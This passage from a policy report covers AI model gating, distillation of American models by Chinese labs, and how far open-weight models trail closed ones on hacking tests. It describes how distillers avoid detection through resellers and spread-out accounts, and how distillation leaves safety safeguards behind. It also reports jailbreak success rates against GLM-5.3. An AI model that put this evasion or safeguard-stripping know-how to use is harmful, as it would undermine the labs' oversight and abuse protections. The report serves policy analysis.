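Other developers would fill part of the gap. Nvidia, Meta, IBM and the French company Mistral signed a July 2026 statement defending open weights, and a Chinese ban would give such developers more customers. Until they caught up, users would have less choice and probably higher prices. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) forecast higher costs for many businesses. Columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t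 killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that the loss could hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than the Chinese AI industry.

Foreign customers could still send requests to the Chinese labs' own computers. That would protect them from an American order, but they would have to trust a Chinese company with their data and accept that Beijing could stop the service. Many governments would refuse to use it for anything sensitive.

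A complete ban looks unlikely for now. Chinese labs have won foreign users largely by publishing cheap, capable models, and the automatic licences in the October draft suggest officials want this to continue. They might change their minds if, for example, someone used a Chinese open model to attack China. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* sensibly advised users in the summer not to assume that every future model would be open, and to have another provider ready.

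Washington could also weaken this hedge by restricting Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026, after reports that the American government was considering such limits, start-ups and large technology companies publicly defended the models. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the other side in Washington that week, according to an Axios report cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. A restriction couldn't erase copies already held abroad, but it could stop American cloud companies from running the models for foreign customers. A country that could run its own copy on its own computers would be much less exposed.

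A partial restriction is more likely than a ban, and MiniMax has already shown what it might look like. Chinese labs would continue publishing good general models but reserve the strongest cyber abilities for approved users in China. Most foreign businesses would barely notice, but a foreign bank that wanted the best tool for finding flaws in its own software would need approval to get it from an American lab and might not be able to get it from a Chinese one.

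## Distillation, open weights and how long a gate can hold

A lab that can't get permission to use the best American model can still try to copy its abilities. It can question the model through accounts that hide who is asking, then train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. A government that decides who may use a model therefore also influences who can copy it. How long that influence lasts depends on how soon outsiders would reach the same abilities anyway, by copying or by their own work.

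### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and then picks one. In the kind of distillation that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean made popular in 2015, a "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities of a stronger "teacher". If p(y) is the teacher's probability for the token y and q(y) is the student's, training adjusts the student to reduce the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

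KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) × ln[p(y) / q(y)]

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens. It is zero if the student matches the teacher exactly and positive otherwise. Suppose both models complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and only three answers are possible.

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| Student | 60% | 30% | 10% |

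The KL divergence here is about 0.23. Training would raise the probability the student assigns to Canberra. It would also move the student's ratio of Sydney to Melbourne, the two wrong answers, from three toward the teacher's ratio of a little over two.

An outsider who pays for a model through an API usually sees only the text. The outsider can train on that text by minimising −ln q(y) for each token the teacher generated. With unlimited samples, this has the same effect as minimising the KL divergence, because the average of −ln q(y) differs from the divergence only by an amount that depends on the teacher alone. But it takes far more data. The outsider would need roughly 3,200 answers to the same question to estimate Melbourne's 3 per cent to within about a tenth of its value, while someone with the teacher's weights can read the number off after running the question once.

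Text has advantages too. It works even if the two models divide words into tokens differently, and the outsider can throw away bad answers. If a teacher solves a programming problem 40 per cent of the time, five attempts will include at least one correct solution 92 per cent of the time. An outsider who can check the solutions and trains only on the correct ones may produce a student that beats the teacher's average.

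### What a student can learn

Reasoning in mathematics and programming transfers very well from one model to another. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving the same 32-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning alone brought it to 47 per cent on a hard American mathematics competition. Training it instead on about 800,000 examples, including worked answers from R1, brought it to 72.6 per cent. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues used only 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by a Google model. After 26 minutes of training on 16 chips, their model solved 15 of the same competition's 30 problems, up from 8.

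A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so the student model must have already had most of the knowledge and learned from them how to use it. Distillation is worse at supplying knowledge the student lacks. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style but not its accuracy, except on tasks the training examples covered well. A lab therefore needs a strong model of its own before it can gain much from copying a better one.

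Some traits can pass between models through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a student model on the lists. The student also came to prefer owls, but only if both models had started from the same base model. A Chinese lab copying an American model wouldn't have the same base, so its model probably wouldn't pick up traits this way.

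Distillation transfers safeguards poorly, so it can spread an ability without the precautions that came with it. A student model trained only on helpful answers about code gets no examples of refusals. Training on a commercial model's answers also doesn't copy the filters and monitoring around that model.

### The accusations and the replies

The most detailed accusations are in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but it said three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

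| Lab | Exchanges | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, and rewriting politically sensitive questions to suit censors |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and using and coordinating tools |

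DeepSeek's accounts did more than copy Claude's answers. They had Claude grade other answers, so that its scores could guide reinforcement learning, and write out the reasoning behind a finished response. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic said it had identified the labs with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. In Moonshot's case, it said the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic's account is fairly specific, but outsiders can't check the attribution because the company hasn't published the records.

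In the same month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to The Next Web. In June, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).

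None of the accused labs seems to have answered Anthropic's figures point by point. China's commerce ministry responded to the charge against Moonshot in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The statement flatly rejects the idea that Chinese companies distilled American models, and adds that distillation is common in both countries. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and legitimate, and says labs routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to copying a competitor's model without permission, through accounts opened under false pretences.

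The American government had started to respond in April. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced on 22 April. It would require the government to assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow it to impose sanctions on them. In a memo the next day, the White House promised to share intelligence with American labs and look for ways to hold the culprits accountable. After the accusation against Moonshot, officials also threatened investigations and sanctions. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, argues that the April memo should have been accompanied by measures on advanced chips, because labs need them to use what they copy.

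### What a campaign costs

Anthropic counted exchanges rather than tokens, so any cost estimate depends on how long the exchanges were. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the company's strongest general models that winter, had a list price of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. At those prices, an exchange that reads 20,000 tokens and writes 2,000, which is plausible for a coding agent, costs 15 cents.

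| Lab | Short exchanges (2,000 tokens read, 2,000 written) | Medium (20,000 and 2,000) | Long (50,000 and 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $9,000 | $23,000 | $56,000 |
| Moonshot AI | $0.2 million | $0.5 million | $1.3 million |
| MiniMax | $0.8 million | $2.0 million | $4.9 million |
| All three | $1.0 million | $2.5 million | $6.2 million |

The real bill may have been smaller, because agents resend much of the same text, which costs less than new text. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens on either Opus model cost about $85. At that rate, the medium-length exchanges of all three labs would have cost about $310,000. That excludes any reseller markup and what the three labs spent on staff and training.

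Even $6.2 million is less than 1% of the $1 billion or more that Woodward and Rogoyski expect a frontier training run to cost by late 2027. The comparison understates the full cost of distillation, since a lab still has to build a strong base model before the answers are much use. Still, it shows that raising prices wouldn't stop distillation. If Anthropic had charged ten times as much, the campaigns would still have been a bargain for a company with a good base model, and Anthropic would have lost its honest customers first.

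### How much distillation explains

The House committees on homeland security and on the Chinese Communist Party jointly investigated Chinese models and reported in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Anthropic had said much the same in February and concluded that export controls on chips work better than they seem to.

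There are good reasons to doubt that copying explains most of it. Fable is unlikely to be the main source of Kimi K3. It was on sale for about three days in June before Anthropic switched it off, and for another fifteen between its return and K3's release on 16 July. Moonshot can't have trained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch in that time, so Fable's answers could only have helped with post-training, the last stage of training. Quartz (2026) reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of building a platform to distil American models on a large scale, and of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. If he is right about the servers, they are part of the explanation too.

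Post-training can matter a great deal, though. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3, announced in August, used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. Z.ai may have done this without copying anyone, but its example shows that a lab can improve an existing model a lot in about two months, so eighteen days of access to Fable might have been useful.

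A model that only imitates another should be worse than the original, at least on average. Critics alleged that Z.ai's GLM-5.1 was a distillation of Claude Opus 4.6. Security researchers at Dualuse tested GLM-5.1 on finding and exploiting flaws they had discovered themselves, including one that let them take over accounts at a big American bank, and it did better than Opus 4.6. Z.ai could have got that result by selecting the best of Claude's answers to train on, but further training of its own would explain it equally well.

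The small number of exchanges doesn't show how much distillation helped these labs. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a trivial part of the trillions of tokens in a base model's training, but they are 150 times the number of examples in the s1 experiment. Most likely, distillation saved the labs some months and a lot of experiments in areas such as coding and tool use, while their base models, chips and engineers accounted for most of the rest of their progress.

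### Catching the copiers

A single request from a distiller looks innocent. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, which any business might send. The labs therefore look for patterns across many accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of similar requests about one narrow ability. To avoid detection, distillers buy access through resellers, spread requests over many accounts and mix them with ordinary traffic. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

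Fraudulent accounts can be so rare that even a good detector flags more honest customers than frauds. Suppose a lab has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent. A detector that catches 95 per cent of the frauds and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest customers will flag 22,800 fraudulent accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones. The lab therefore needs a further check, such as proof of identity, before it bans anyone. Anthropic has tightened verification for the education, research and start-up programmes that fraudsters used most, and is working on ways to make its answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers.

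### What a gate changes

A gate makes distillation much easier to detect, because 24,000 fake accounts can't hide among a hundred approved organisations whose identities the lab has checked. An unusual volume of requests would also stand out. Anyone who wants to copy the model has to get access through an approved organisation, by bribing an employee or stealing a login.

Gating a model makes those logins more valuable, because a stolen login then gives the thief access they can't buy instead of just saving them the price of the tokens. It also makes the weights more tempting to steal, since they would give the thief the model itself and its full output probabilities. The government should therefore expect more attacks on the labs and their partners after it restricts a model, and an approved hospital with poor security could be the easiest target.

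Labs can still distill the public models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so a lab that distills Fable can learn from most of Mythos's programming ability, though Fable's safeguards withhold the hacking ability. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is much weaker at writing exploits than at other tasks. If so, keeping dangerous answers out of the public version slowed the copying of hacking ability. But a lab can also start with a model that has general programming skill and train it to hack.

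A simple calculation shows how long a gate can delay a competitor. Suppose the competitor would need *d* months to develop an ability by itself, or *c* months to copy it once it can query a public model that has it. If the gate lasts *g* months, the competitor catches up after whichever is shorter:

delay = the smaller of (g + c) and d

With *d* at seven months and *c* at two, a one-month gate produces a delay of three months, and a five-month gate a delay of seven. Keeping the gate closed for a year adds no further delay, because by then the competitor has built the ability independently. The delay is shorter if another lab sells a similar model to the public, since the competitor can copy that one instead. Long gates therefore mostly hurt customers at home, and the government gains little from them unless it expects independent development to take much longer than it does now.

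### Outsiders at home

An American start-up has the same reasons as a Chinese lab to copy a leading model, but more to lose. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models, and a start-up that breaks them can lose its account and face a lawsuit in an American court. The labs' legal protection has gaps. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, so it doesn't cover someone who finds a lab's outputs on a public website. Copyright may not cover them either, because the US Copyright Office doesn't regard text written entirely by a machine as having an author. But few investors would want to fund a company whose main product depends on those gaps.

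The restrictions therefore fall hardest on the developers who obey them. An American start-up may not train on text from Fable, but it may train freely on GLM-5.3, using the full probabilities. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published that model's weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. If Z.ai did learn from American models, the start-up would be using American work indirectly, through a Chinese company.

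The House committees want the United States to build its own competitive open-weight models, and found that it now has none at the price and quality customers want. The labs could help by licensing some outputs, excluding the most dangerous subjects, to American developers of smaller models. They have no commercial reason to do so, but the government could ask for this in return for the work it already does to protect their models from copying.

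### How far behind the open models are

The British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, assessed Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In the first, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The second is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI had used on earlier models.

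| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full completions of the attack | Not stated | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3 was well behind by these measures. But no model had completed the network attack before the spring, and by July Kimi K3 had done it once, without its safeguards preventing the attempt. It was about to become free to download.

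The institutes called the results preliminary. They turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got much less out of them. Testing without safeguards is still the right comparison for judging a gate, because a gate exists to withhold what a model can do without them. The estimate of K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone, which covers a single piece of software. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a route to the target.

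Testers estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when the best closed models were as good as today's open ones. UK AISI and CAISI did this separately for GLM-5.2. Epoch AI keeps an index of general ability, and its analyst Barry made the same kind of comparison for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Tester | Open-weight models | What the tests covered | Months behind |
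|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 |

CAISI found open models closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, while Epoch AI found the opposite. The difference probably comes from the choice of tests and models, so no single figure is reliable on its own, but all the estimated lags are between four and seven months. UK AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests.

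GLM-5.3 is the hardest case to judge. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, which the company had restricted in April. They wrote that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". In their simulations, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, but never got past those of the Claude models they tested. The House committees relied on this comparison when they said that the six-month American lead no longer holds in cybersecurity.

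Barry's estimate is less alarming, since it puts GLM-5.3 at about the level of the closed frontier in January or February, before Mythos Preview. Z.ai's own results fit either view, because GLM-5.3 appears to have caught up in finding flaws but not yet in exploiting them. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it slightly beat Mythos 5 at finding flaws, with 84.5 per cent against 83.8 on CyberGym, but scored only 54.4 per cent against 78.0 on ExploitBench. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading models.

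Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then published them at the end of August. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the restriction on Mythos-level abilities had lasted a little under five months by then. Open-source maintainers had fixed about 200 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

Open models can help criminals even before they catch up completely. Several South Korean banks and other financial institutions suffered break-ins in late September and early October. According to press accounts cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Defenders use open models as well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models got into its systems.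 Hugging Face didn't need anyone's approval to use GLM-5.2, as it would have for a gated model.

The gap could widen again. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, problems with Chinese chips and the campaign against distillation. Nine months would give defenders more time to repair the world's software, but still not much.

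### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to keep powerful software from foreigners. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. Software sold abroad was usually limited to 40-bit keys, of which there are about a trillion. Netscape therefore made two versions of its browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for almost everyone else.

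Strong encryption spread despite the export controls. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies were soon circulating abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. Printed books were exempt from the controls, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe later scanned in a new version. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government lifted most limits on ordinary commercial products in January 2000.

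The controls mostly affected people who weren't trying to get round them. Millions of foreigners used the weak browser because it was the one they were offered. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of its 40-bit messages in eight days with about 120 workstations. In 2015, after the policy had ended, security researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers, including American ones, into using the weak encryption. If a government makes labs sell foreigners a model that is worse at finding security flaws, it might leave similar weaknesses in software its own citizens use.

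Frontier AI is much harder to reproduce than a cipher. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a published description and run it on any home computer. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of scarce chips, a lot of electricity and perhaps a billion dollars, and export controls on chips can slow down anyone who tries. This difficulty is the main reason to expect a gate on a new model to last for months, whereas encryption software spread despite the controls almost from the beginning.

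The difference largely disappears once someone publishes the weights. At one byte each, GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters fit on a cheap portable drive. Running the model at full size takes at least five data-centre chips, compared with 35 for Kimi K3. Most home computers still can't run GLM-5.3 at that size, but a small company or a criminal group can rent enough chips by the hour. A government could ask cloud companies to check who is renting or what they are running, but it couldn't do much about people who own the chips.
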